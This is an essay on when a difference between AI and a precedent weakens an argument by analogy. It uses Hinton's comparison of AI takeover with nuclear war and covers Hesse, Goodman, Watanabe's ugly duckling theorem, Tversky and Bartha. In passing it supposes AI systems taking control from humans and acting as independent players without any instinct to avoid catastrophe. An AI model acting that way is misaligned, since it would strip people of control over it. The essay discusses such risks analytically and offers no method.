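# When a difference between AI and a precedent counts against the comparison

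## Arguments from precedent and the reply that AI is different

An argument from analogy supports a claim about one case by pointing to a better-known case. Lawyers, scientists and politicians all argue this way. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) especially need such arguments because much of what they want to know concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The precedents they use most are human evolution, nuclear weapons, wild and domesticated animals, electricity, the Industrial Revolution, the human brain and the arrival of an alien species.

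Some of these comparisons support alarm about AI and some support calm, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reply that AI is different. This is always true, because any two cases differ in some way, so its truth alone cannot settle whether a comparison holds. A critic who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons merely because AI differs from them would have to reject every other comparison too, including the ones the critic relies on. A difference counts against a comparison only when it bears on the conclusion, and whether it does depends on the argument's structure.

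### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form in three lines:

1. S is similar to T in certain known respects.
2. S has a further feature Q.
3. Therefore T also has Q, or some feature Q* similar to Q.

S is the precedent, or known case (philosophers usually call it the "source"), and T is the target, the case the conclusion is about, which in these debates is usually advanced AI. The premises give the conclusion some support but never guarantee it. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several of them have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think they have inhabitants too.

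Arguments of this form have often gone wrong. Norton's *The Material Theory of Induction* notes that the depressions Galileo found on the moon resemble seas on Earth and that lines on the surface of Mars resemble canals, but the moon has no seas of water and Mars has no canals. Good and bad arguments share this form, so telling them apart requires a more detailed description.

The economist John Maynard Keynes supplied part of the usual vocabulary in 1921. The positive analogy is the set of known similarities. The negative analogy is the set of known differences, both features of the precedent that the target lacks and features of the target that the precedent lacks. The encyclopedia adds a third term, the neutral analogy, for features of the precedent that may or may not have a counterpart in the target. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin compared lightning with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory.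 His positive analogy was a list of twelve similarities, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal also attracted the laboratory fluid, but Franklin said he did not know whether it would attract lightning. That feature belonged to the neutral analogy, and he wanted to infer that lightning shared it.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, arranged such arguments in a table with one column for each case (1966). Horizontal relations connect a feature of the precedent with its counterpart in the target, as similar or different. Vertical relations connect the features of a single case, mostly as cause and effect. For example, the similarity between the Earth having a moon and Mars having moons is a horizontal relation, while any effect of a moon on a planet's ability to support life is a vertical one. Reid listed many similarities between the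 planets but said little about how a moon or rotation would help to produce life, which is a large part of why his argument looks weak.

The vertical relations matter most for the reply that AI is different. In a passage that Norton quotes and generalizes, Hesse wrote that an argument from analogy is strong if the shared features have a favourable causal relation to the inferred one, and weak or invalid if the differences "tend causally to prevent" it. A difference with no such causal effect does not weaken the argument. The link of an argument from precedent is the stated reason why the shared features should lead to the conclusion. In Hesse's terms, it is a vertical relation in the precedent, together with some reason to expect the same relation in the target.

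### Nuclear war and AI takeover

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In an interview that CNN (2023) broadcast that May, he said that "if there is a nuclear war, we all lose," and that the same is true if AI takes control from humans. He argued that China and the United States should be able to reach an agreement about it because everyone faces the same risk.

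Hinton's conclusion is about agreement between rivals, which is easy to miss because the part of his remark about nuclear weapons is more memorable. BigDATAwire's *AI Threat ‘Like Nuclear Weapons,’ Hinton Says* (2023) reported his view that AI poses a threat on a par with the use of nuclear weapons. That claim is about the size of the danger, so other differences between AI and nuclear weapons are relevant to it. For instance, how fast a bomb kills matters when comparing the two dangers but hardly affects whether two governments can sign a treaty.

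In Hesse's columns the argument about agreement looks like this:

| | Precedent: nuclear war | Target: AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Every country loses | Every country loses |
| Positive analogy | Two rival powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, hold most of the means | Two rival powers, the United States and China, hold most of the means |
| Negative analogy | The bomb has one use | AI has many uses |
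| Negative analogy | Weapons do not act on their own | AI systems may act on their own |
| Negative analogy | Rivals could partly check each other's arsenals | Rivals can hardly check each other's AI work |
| Neutral analogy | The rivals faced each other round after round, and deterrence became stable | Nobody knows whether the AI race leaves time for this |
| Conclusion | The rivals agreed on non-proliferation and arms control | So the United States and China can agree on measures against takeover |

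The second row rests on figures like those in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), which puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15. The left-hand cell of the last row comes from Hinton's remarks in Shanghai in July 2025, when, according to News Sniffer's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, he compared the cooperation he had in mind with Soviet-American work on non-proliferation. He did not mention in the CNN interview that the nuclear rivals had reached agreements, although the inference needs that premise.

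The vertical relation is the step from the first row to the last. A government that would lose from the disaster has its own reason to prevent it, whatever it thinks of its rival. Hinton's other remarks make it fairly clear that he relies on this step. He told CNN that agreement is very hard to get on things like wars fought with robots, and in Shanghai he again called cooperation unlikely on cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and fake videos. In those cases one country's loss can be another's gain, which removes the reason to agree.

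People can also dispute where a feature belongs in the table. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain from cooperating but may each find it more rational to betray the other. He writes that players who meet in the game repeatedly can reach stability, as they did through deterrence during the Cold War. He thinks nothing about AI is stable, which would move the row on repeated rounds from the neutral analogy to the negative.

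### Possible or likely

A comparison can support the conclusion that something is possible and worth investigating, or the stronger conclusion that it is likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as two conceptions of plausibility. On the "modal" conception, a plausible hypothesis has passed a first screening and deserves further inquiry, and plausibility has no degrees. On the "probabilistic" conception, the analogy makes it rational to believe the hypothesis to some degree. Weaker conclusions are easier to support. Susan Stebbing found Reid's argument about the planets "suggestive" because he concluded so little from it, whereas John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

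Hinton drew both kinds of conclusion within a few sentences. He told CNN that China and the United States "might" be able to agree, and then, after the nuclear comparison, that they "should" be able to. Earlier in the interview, he had named a difference that affects the two conclusions unequally. He said he had not signed a petition to halt work on AI because people in China would not stop if people in America did, and because it is "very hard to verify" whether anyone is doing the work.

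Suppose he is right that the nuclear rivals could check on each other better. Each government in the AI race must then allow for cheating by the other, which makes an agreement less likely, perhaps much less, but still possible. Both governments still stand to lose from a takeover, so both have a motive to look for a method of inspection, and the advice to explore an agreement is about as good as it was. To damage the weaker conclusion as well, a critic would have to attack the motive. A government that thought a takeover would never happen, and that the race would have a winner, would not believe it shared a danger with its rival. Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which comes close to that view.

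Another example is Hinton's comparison of people to the owner of a tiger cub, in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He says the owner should worry unless very sure that the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up. Someone might reply that engineers can shape an AI system far more thoroughly than anyone can train a tiger. Even if that is true, people still have reason to worry, because thorough training doesn't make them very sure of what the system will want. The reply would be stronger against an argument that AI will *probably* turn on its makers because tigers do, but Hinton did not argue that. He gave his estimate of the chance of a takeover, 10 to 20 percent, separately and called it a "wild guess".

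### Three grades of the reply

Two British negligence cases of 1932, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as examples, show how much appeals to difference can vary in quality. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the House of Lords held the manufacturer of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail inside it. The manufacturer owed a duty of care partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. In *Farr v. Butters*, a defective crane injured a workman, and the principle from *Donoghue* did not apply. A lawyer could have argued that a crane is not a bottle. This is a bare difference, because it is true but comes with no reason why it should affect the outcome. The lawyer could instead have argued that a workman can inspect a crane before using it. This is a difference with a reason, because it removes part of the basis for the duty.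 Proof that this workman had the opportunity to inspect the crane, and even knew of its defects, makes it a difference with evidence.

Bare differences are common in arguments about AI, and they often concern features that the comparison doesn't rely on. Hinton has warned of an AI crisis like the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, such as a cyberattack on power infrastructure or an outage that disrupts the financial system for a week. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* reports that he stressed he was comparing the scale of the two crises and did not mean a nuclear accident. The reply that a data centre has no reactor core is correct but irrelevant to a comparison of scale. A bare difference may still be worth reconsidering, because someone may later find a reason why it matters.

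In remarks reported by RBC-Ukraine, Hinton himself distinguishes AI from the atomic bomb, which he described as good for only one thing. This difference matters only if it affects whether rivals can agree, and it could, because a state has more to lose by limiting AI. A state that limits its bombs gives up a weapon, while a state that limits AI may also give up medicines and economic growth. Kluth similarly notes that the upside of nuclear technology was mainly electricity and that the benefits of superintelligence could be much larger. This is a serious objection to a treaty that would stop AI development altogether, but a much weaker one to Hinton's narrower proposal, because an AI system that has taken control is of no use to the government that built it.

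To Kluth, the most striking difference is that AI models may become players themselves, without the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. This counts against any plan to deter AI systems as the superpowers deterred each other. But the parties to Hinton's agreement are governments, which still have that instinct. If anything, an AI that does not fear disaster gives Washington and Beijing another motive to agree.

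A difference with evidence requires support both that the difference is real and that it has the alleged effect on the conclusion. One of Norton's historical cases has both kinds of support. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, physicists saw that heat flows from hotter regions to colder ones much as a fluid flows, and they inferred that heat is a conserved substance. Somebody who objected at the time that heat is not wet would have offered only a bare difference. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work, so heat is not conserved and the inference failed.

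Hinton's point about verification has not reached this grade. There is a good reason behind it, but someone would still have to show that inspectors cannot detect large AI projects, and that the nuclear agreements depended on better inspection than AI allows. Evidence can also favour the comparison. The Korea Times notes that in November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI from making decisions about nuclear weapons, which shows that the two rivals can agree on something involving AI. But their agreement restricts nuclear command and not the development of AI models, so it is much stronger evidence that a wider agreement is possible than that one is likely.

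Judging the reply that AI is different takes four steps. The first is to state the link between the precedent and AI that the comparison relies on, since only then can anyone tell which differences could break it. The second is to decide who has the burden of proof, meaning who must support their claim or lose the point. Otherwise, the person who makes the comparison and the person who rejects it can each wait for the other to produce an argument. The third is to test the difference by reasoning, past cases or experiment. The last is to check that the critic applies the same standard to all comparisons, because people choose their comparisons selectively. A critic who accepts a difference as fatal to an unwelcome comparison should be ready to accept an equally good one against a comparison they like.

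## Why some difference can always be found

Any two cases, whether or not they involve AI, are alike in some ways and different in others, because things have so many properties. Philosophers and psychologists worked this out while asking what it means to call two things similar.

Any two things have endlessly many properties in common and endlessly many differences, so sharing many properties can't be what makes things similar. In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin imagined someone listing what plums and lawnmowers have in common. Both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and a person could drop either of them.

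### Goodman and Quine on shared properties

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the best-known attack on this answer in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). If two things are similar when they share at least one property, everything is similar to everything, and if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The remaining option is to say that one pair is more similar than another if it shares more properties, but Goodman replied that every pair shares the same number.

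His example is a universe of three things. If a property is just a class of things, any two of the three share exactly two properties, because both belong to the class containing only those two and to the class of all three. A larger universe has more classes, but every pair still shares the same number of properties.

The logician W. V. Quine (1969) described the same problem. If we say that one thing is more like a second than a third because it shares more properties with the second, he wrote, we are left with the "unpromising task of settling what to count as a property." Treating properties as sets doesn't help, because any two things belong together to any number of sets. For example, AI and evolution both belong to the set whose members are AI, evolution and the Eiffel Tower, but we wouldn't call that a resemblance.

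Goodman considered counting only the important properties, but objected that importance changes with the person and the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape, size and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares mainly about its weight and the passenger about its owner and destination. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them. He also described three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look more alike because both liquids are colourless, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third because both hold water.

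Naming the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, because calling two things similar in having a certain property only means that both have it. Hinton's comparison, for example, can be stated as "AI takeover is like nuclear war in that every country loses." This makes two claims, that every country loses from nuclear war and that every country loses from an AI takeover. People can check each claim without deciding how alike the two are overall.

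Another of Goodman's strictures concerns prediction, the purpose of most arguments from precedent. Suppose a scientist plots several measurements of a material's pressure and volume. A straight line and a curve can both pass through all the points but predict different values for the next measurement. Whatever the next value is, some curve joins it to all the earlier ones. Goodman was therefore sure that the future will be like the past, but said he had no idea in what way. Competition over AI is equally certain to resemble the nuclear arms race in some respect and differ from it in another, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict whether the rivals will reach an agreement.

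### The ugly duckling theorem

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a more careful version of Goodman's count. He named the result after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

The simplest proof counts the subsets of n things that all differ from one another. A predicate is a phrase, such as "is white", that is true of some things and false of others. Here, two predicates count as the same if they are true of the same things, so each predicate corresponds to one subset. A predicate can be either true or false of each of the n things, so there are 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ predicates.

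Any two of the things share a predicate if it is true of both. That settles two of the decisions and leaves n − 2 open, so the pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. A predicate separates the pair if it is true of exactly one of them. There are two ways to choose which one, and n − 2 decisions remain open in each case, so 2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ predicates separate the pair. These numbers are the same for every pair because the calculation uses only the fact that the two things are different.

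For AI, nuclear weapons, evolution and electricity, n is 4, so there are 16 predicates. For any two of these objects, four predicates are true of both, eight are true of only one, and four are true of neither. The table gives an example of each of the eight predicates that are true of AI. The other eight are their negations.

| Predicate | True of | Its negation is true of |
|---|---|---|
| Has an English name | All four | None of them |
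| Is a technology | AI, nuclear weapons, electricity | Evolution |
| First appeared after 1900 | AI, nuclear weapons | Evolution, electricity |
| Is something other than electricity | AI, nuclear weapons, evolution | Electricity |
| First appeared after 1950 | AI | Nuclear weapons, evolution, electricity |
| Was not a technology in use in 1945 | AI, evolution | Nuclear weapons, electricity |
| Can appear on a household's monthly bill | AI, electricity | Nuclear weapons, evolution |
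| Is not a bomb | AI, evolution, electricity | Nuclear weapons |

AI and nuclear weapons share the predicates in the first four rows. In each of the last four rows, both the predicate and its negation separate them, for a total of eight. AI and evolution share a different set of four, which includes having an English name and not being a bomb, and eight predicates separate them too. With twenty cases instead of four, there would be 1,048,576 predicates, and any two cases would share 262,144 and differ on 524,288.

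Goodman's version treats every class of things as a property, which many philosophers would dispute. Watanabe's version does not need this assumption. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, it starts from the most specific predicates in some range, called atoms. A die roll has six, from "lands one" to "lands six". Joining atoms with "or" produces every other predicate in the range, such as "lands on an even number", for a total of 2⁶ = 64. Each thing satisfies exactly one atom, and the counting is then the same as before, with n as the number of atoms.

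Suppose we measure how much two things resemble each other by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that at least one of them has. For AI and nuclear weapons, this gives 4 ÷ (4 + 8), or one third. The result is the same for every other pair, for any finite number of atoms, so by this measure a raven resembles a desk as much as it resembles a magpie.

### Ways out of the theorem

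Nobody accepts that result about ravens, so at least one assumption behind it must be false. One assumption is that every possible predicate, however contrived, stands for a property. Another is that resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. A third is that the predicates include every combination that "and", "or" and "not" can form. Predicates that necessarily apply to the same things count once, so two shapes that are both triangular and both trilateral have only one similarity in that respect.

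Blumson (2018), in *Two Conceptions of Similarity*, concludes that infinity is not the source of the absurdity, because it also arises for four cases and sixteen predicates. Some writers suspect infinity because there are infinitely many predicates, such as "is one year old", "is two years old" and so on. Blumson notes that if there are infinitely many possible things and every class of them is a property, any two things share infinitely many properties and also differ in infinitely many. A critic could then never list all the differences, and the fraction above would be undefined, which is why a better treatment of infinity might seem to solve the problem.

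A more popular response is to deny that every predicate stands for a property. The philosopher David Lewis distinguished sparse properties from abundant ones, which include any collection of things, however miscellaneous. On his view, only sharing sparse properties makes things alike. "Is a technology" might count as a sparse property, but "is AI, evolution or the Eiffel Tower" presumably would not.

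It is hard to say which properties are sparse. Lewis pointed to the few that physics lists, such as mass and charge, but ordinary objects seldom resemble each other in those respects, and surely neither do AI and evolution. Blumson tests several more general rules. One counts a property only if something actually has it. This removes some predicates, but none that either member of an actual pair satisfies, so every pair still has a similarity of one third. Another rule counts only the atoms. Since nothing satisfies more than one atom, two different things then share no properties, and every pair has a similarity of zero.

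David Armstrong proposed a rule in between. If an object has two properties a and b, then "a and b" is also a property, but a predicate that joins two different properties with "or" is not. This rule excludes too much. The predicate "red" is equivalent to "red, or both red and square", so if "red" and "red and square" are different properties, "red" joins two properties with "or" and the rule excludes it. The same goes for "square". No object can therefore have both properties, and the same argument applies to any other pair, so each object can have only one property. Different objects again share nothing. Blumson claims that these failures are no accident, but not that he has refuted every possible account of sparse properties.

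His own solution is to keep all the properties and give them different weights. "Red and square" weighs at least as much as "red", and "red or green" weighs no more than "red", because red or green things are more varied than red things. But the weights can still add up to infinity. A two-kilogram object is more like a three-kilogram one than a ten-kilogram one, so "weighs between one and four kilograms" should have some weight, and so should the infinitely many narrower ranges that include both two and three kilograms. Weighting is still the most convincing response, since it explains how two swans can be more alike than a swan and a duckling without excluding any properties.

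Weighting properties creates a problem for anyone who argues from a precedent, because whoever sets the weights also determines the result. If "is a technology" has all the weight, AI is exactly like nuclear weapons and nothing like evolution. If "can appear on a household's monthly bill" has all the weight, AI is exactly like electricity and nothing like nuclear weapons. Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, whereas Goodman thought that weights reflect people's interests. On either view, the weights in an argument about AI need a justification, and counting the differences cannot provide one. The justification has to come from the conclusion and from the link that is supposed to carry it over to AI.

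Logic alone cannot determine the weights either. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, grouped his theorem with another of Goodman's puzzles, about emeralds that are "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green when examined before a certain date, or blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as it fits "green". Most people are sure that "green" is the better guide to the next emerald, but they rely on something besides the logical form of the two words.

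### How people weigh similarities and differences

Psychologists have measured the weights that people use in practice. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed what he called the contrast model. In it, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A).

A and B are the sets of features that a person has in mind for a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is. The weights θ, α and β are zero or more and depend on the task. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) says that people draw a limited list of relevant features from everything they know about a thing. The model is therefore already a weighted comparison, so the ugly duckling theorem doesn't apply to it.

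Even short lists of features contain many differences. Tversky reports an experiment in which 40 people listed the features of 12 vehicles, including a bus, a raft and an elevator, with 70 seconds for each vehicle. They produced 324 features, of which 224 were listed for only one vehicle each. The airplane had 71 features and the sled 21. Another group rated how similar the vehicles were. The ratings rose with the number of shared features (a correlation of 0.68) and fell, more weakly, with the number of distinctive ones (−0.36).

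People can think of more features, both shared and distinctive, for things they know well, so a well-known pair can seem both more similar and more different than a less well-known one. In *Studies of Similarity*, Tversky and Gati gave Israeli undergraduates twenty sets, each containing a well-known pair of countries and a less well-known pair. One group of 30 chose the more similar pair in each set, and another group of 30 chose the more different pair. In one set, 66.7 percent of the first group chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal as the more similar pair, and 70.0 percent of the second group chose the two Germanys as the more different pair.

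If difference were the opposite of similarity, the two percentages would add up to about 100. For the Germanys they add up to 136.7, and the average over all twenty sets was 113.5. Tversky and Gati attribute this to a shift of attention, in which people asked about similarity give more weight to shared features than people asked about difference do. As an invented example, suppose one pair has 10 shared and 8 distinctive features, and another has 4 shared and 3 distinctive. If shared features count double in judgements of similarity, the pairs score 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 and 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, so the first is more similar. If shared features count half in judgements of difference, the pairs score 8 − 5 = 3 and 3 − 2 = 1, so the first is also more different.

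The effect is moderate. The sum was below 100 in five of the twenty sets, and when people rate pairs on a scale instead of choosing between them, their ratings of similarity and difference are almost perfectly opposed (a correlation of −0.98 in two studies that Tversky and Gati cite). Still, people know a great deal about both AI and nuclear weapons. If the result holds for technologies as well as countries, one writer could ask how the two are alike and another how they differ, and both could answer honestly but leave readers with opposite impressions.

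The order of a comparison also affects how much weight people give a difference. When people judge how similar one thing is to another, they concentrate on the first, so the features that only the first has count for more. Tversky and Gati found that students rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea. Across 21 pairs of countries, the average gap was only 0.42 points on a 20-point scale, but it was consistent enough to be statistically significant. AI comes first in "AI is like nuclear weapons", so features that only AI has, such as the ability to act without a human operator, may get more weight than they would if someone asked how similar nuclear weapons are to AI. The order doesn't change whether those features affect the conclusion.

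### What a successful search is worth

Critics of a comparison seldom offer differences as silly as the ones in the table. They look through many and report the one that seems to matter. This is better than picking a difference at random, but the difference they report is weaker evidence against the comparison because they searched through many to find it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a comparison is sound and a critic considers 50 differences, none of which affects the conclusion. Suppose also that each has a 5 percent chance of looking relevant anyway, perhaps because the critic can think of a plausible story about it. If the chances are independent, the critic has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one difference that looks relevant (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The chance is about 40 percent with 10 differences and above 99 percent with 100.

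Now suppose a search of the same length is certain to turn up a relevant-looking difference in an unsound comparison. If someone first thought a comparison was equally likely to be sound or unsound, and then learns that a critic has found such a difference, the probability that it is unsound rises from 50 percent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.92), or about 52 percent, so the discovery is almost no evidence against the comparison.

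A difference named before any search is much better evidence. Suppose there is an even chance that it matters, and that it would look relevant 80 percent of the time if it did and 5 percent of the time if it didn't. If it looks relevant, the probability that it matters is 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94 percent. But readers rarely know how many differences a critic passed over, and a critic who dislikes the conclusion has a motive to keep looking. Readers can still ask for support that doesn't depend on how the critic found the difference, such as a past case in which the same difference changed the outcome.

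The first calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that the differences are independent. Many differences between AI and nuclear weapons come from the single fact that AI is software, so people can copy it cheaply, hide it easily and use it for many purposes. If all 50 differences looked relevant or irrelevant together, the chance of a false alarm would fall back to 5 percent. In an actual search, the chance is somewhere between these two figures, and nobody has measured it.

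The same calculation applies to similarities. A defender who goes through 50 irrelevant similarities, each with a 5 percent chance of looking relevant, also has a 92 percent chance of finding one to present. The theorem likewise yields as many similarities as differences, since AI and nuclear weapons match on eight of the sixteen predicates, counting those that are false of both, and differ on the other eight. Counting twenty differences is no better an argument against the comparison than counting twenty similarities is for it. Hinton would not strengthen his argument for an agreement by adding that AI and nuclear weapons both first appeared in the twentieth century.

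## Stating what the comparison depends on

A comparison can be tested once its author states what it depends on. Hinton's argument depends on the claim that rival governments have a reason to agree because each of them would lose from an AI takeover. A critic can then ask whether each government would lose, or whether something about AI would stop a shared danger from producing an agreement. The critic can also set aside differences that don't affect the argument, such as AI's ability to write poems.

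### Why adding and subtracting fails

Many people weigh all the similarities against all the differences without first stating what the comparison depends on. David Hume wrote that the evidence weakens in proportion as two cases become less similar. Mill described an argument from analogy as a competition between known points of agreement and known points of difference. He thought that if two things share nine out of ten known properties, and we know a good deal about both, the probability that they share another is 0.9.

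The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns this idea into a rule to test it. Let n be the number of known similarities, r the number of features that only the precedent has, and s the number that only the target has. The conclusion gets some support whenever n is at least 1, and the support rises with n and falls with r and s.

In 1964 the philosopher Peter Achinstein found a counterexample to the rule. It compares the relation "has the same colour as" among swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) among line segments. The two relations are similar in three ways. Both are reflexive, since every swan has the same colour as itself and every segment has the same length as itself. Both are symmetric, since if one swan or segment matches a second, the second matches the first. Both are also transitive, since if the first matches a second and the second matches a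 third, the first matches the third. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so the rule gives us some reason to think that congruent line segments gather in groups too.

There is no such reason. Swans gather because of how they live, not because of the logical properties of "same colour". A fourth or fifth similarity of this kind would not strengthen the comparison either.

Counting every difference between a precedent and its target against the comparison is also a mistake, because some differences strengthen the conclusion. In 1993 the planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is today. That makes ancient Mars less like Antarctica, but it strengthens the argument for life there, because cold makes life harder.

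In 1956, the economist Roy Harrod tried to defend the counting approach by treating the known properties of a thing as a random sample of all its properties. If two things match on most of the sampled properties, they should match on most of the rest too. But people don't choose the properties they cite in an argument at random. Advocates of a comparison pick similarities and critics pick differences, so the sample mostly reflects who chose it.

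Textbooks usually add that only relevant similarities and differences matter. This is correct, but it means we can't judge a comparison just by counting them, because we have to know what produces the outcome before we can tell which features are relevant.

### Causes and essential differences

Hesse proposed conditions that do not require a count, two of which directly concern differences. Her causal condition requires that the shared features be causally related to the inferred feature in the precedent, and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the target. Her no-essential-difference condition requires that the target not be known to differ from the precedent in the precedent's essential properties and causal relations. She did not define "essential", but suggested that a property is essential if it has a close causal relation to the known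 similarities.

The causal condition rules out the swan argument, but it also rules out Franklin's argument about lightning, which was a good one. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve similarities and the attraction of the electrical fluid to pointed metal. He knew only that they went together in the laboratory, which was enough to justify an experiment. A strong correlation can therefore serve as a link when nobody knows the mechanism.

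A causal relation in the precedent is not enough, either. *The Material Theory of Induction* gives the example of fish and whales. Living under water is causally connected with having gills, but whales live under water and have no gills. They meet the same need for oxygen by coming up for air. Someone who looked only at fish could describe the causal relation correctly and still wrongly conclude that whales have gills.

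Hesse applied the no-essential-difference condition too broadly, to an analogy as a whole. She thought the comparison of heat with a fluid became unacceptable once physicists knew that heat can turn into work. This discovery does rule out the inference that heat is a substance. But the equations for heat flow and fluid flow still have the same form, so any result that depends only on the equations carries over. Because the same difference can be essential to one conclusion and not to another, the encyclopedia argues that what counts as essential should vary with the argument.

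### Determination rules

The most exact account of a link comes from early research on AI. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, wanted a strategy that they could program into a system so that it would draw conclusions by analogy "only when it should." Their answer was the determination rule. If P determines Q, then cases that are alike in P are alike in Q. In the simplest version, P and Q are features that a thing either has or lacks, and the rule is

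∀x(P(x) → Q(x)) ∨ ∀x(P(x) → ¬Q(x)).

Under the rule, either everything that has P also has Q, or nothing that has P has Q. The rule alone doesn't determine which is true. If the precedent has both P and Q, the second option is false, so everything with P has Q. If the target has P, it must then have Q as well, which makes the argument from analogy a deductive proof.

When several factors together determine an outcome, the rule is

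Q = F(P₁, …, Pₘ),

where F is a function that nobody needs to know in detail. Davies and Russell's example, as the encyclopedia adapts it, is the value of a used car to a particular buyer. Suppose that six factors determine it: year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If the buyer values one car at $8,000 and a second car matches it on all six, the second is also worth $8,000 to that buyer. The rule alone could not have produced this figure, so the first car does real work in the argument. By contrast, someone who already knew the general law that every car of this description is worth $8,000 would not need a precedent at all.

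The example also shows what makes a difference relevant. If the first car belonged to a plumber and the second to a dentist, the inference is unaffected, because the owner's job is not among the six factors. If the second car has 60,000 more miles on it, the inference fails, because mileage is one of them. The critic who points this out has shown only that the first car's price doesn't establish the second's. The two cars may still have the same value, since mileage may make no difference to this buyer.

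Few outcomes are determined so neatly. A later paper, *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988), therefore offers a statistical counterpart of determination, called "uniformity", and defines relevance in both logical and probabilistic terms. Either way, someone first has to find the factors. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that meperidine, a synthetic compound with a structure like morphine's, made the tails of mice curve into an S. Until then only morphine had done this. Without a list of everything that determines whether a compound relieves pain, he guessed that meperidine might do so too, and tests on animals and eventually humans confirmed this. Researchers test drugs on animals partly to catch reactions that no theory led them to expect.

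Arguments about AI are more like Schaumann's than like the car buyer's. Nobody has a complete list of what determines whether two great powers sign a treaty. A determination rule is still a useful target, because trying to write one exposes hidden assumptions. But defending the rule is at least as hard as defending the original comparison.

### Critical factors

In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha developed the articulation model, which doesn't require a complete list. He also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on analogy, so its criticisms of the other theories come from a participant in the debate.

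Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, sets out the model as a procedure. The advocate first states the connection between the shared features and the conclusion in the precedent. This connection may be a cause, a proof, an explanation or a statistical relation, and the features essential to it are the critical factors. The comparison then has to pass two tests. At least one critical factor must be known to have a counterpart in the target ("overlap"), and none may be known to lack one ("no critical disanalogy"). If the comparison passes both, its conclusion is a serious possibility that deserves investigation.

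Bartha illustrates the procedure with an example from geometry. Among rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, and the question is whether the cube also has the largest volume among boxes whose edges have the same total length. The connection in the precedent is the proof about rectangles. Let the sides be x and y, with x + y = c for a fixed c. The area is x(c − x), and its derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2. Then y = c/2 as well, so the rectangle is a square.

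The critical factors are whatever this proof uses: a formula for the perimeter, a formula for the area, the fixed perimeter and a theorem about finding maxima. Boxes have a counterpart for each, including a theorem about maxima of functions of two variables. They also have an extra dimension, more corners and more faces, but the proof doesn't depend on rectangles lacking these. The conjecture is therefore reasonable, and it is true. If the three edges add up to c, the volume is xy(c − x − y). Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives 2x + y = c and x + 2y = c, so x = y = c/3, and the third edge is also c/3.

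The critical factors in Hinton's argument include the losses each government would suffer and each government's awareness of them. Time to negotiate during the AI race may also be critical. Nobody knows whether there will be enough, but under Bartha's second test, the comparison fails only if we know that a critical factor is missing.

This tolerance of ignorance is also the model's main weakness, because a comparison passes even if only one critical factor has a known counterpart and everything else is unknown. According to the encyclopedia itself, the model may be too vague or too permissive. The weakness matters little for Hinton's claim, which is hedged with "might", because the model is meant to show only that a conclusion is worth investigating. But a critic could fairly refuse to accept a stronger claim on this basis.

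### Norton's local facts

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, doubts that any general list of conditions can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each new condition handles some counterexamples and leaves others to intuition. *The Material Theory of Induction* argues that particular facts about the two cases justify the inference, and that people should study those facts instead of refining the conditions.

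His clearest example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw bright points appear in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight, then grow and join the lit area. On Earth, the rising sun lights mountain peaks before the plains. Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains and calculated that the highest were about four miles tall.

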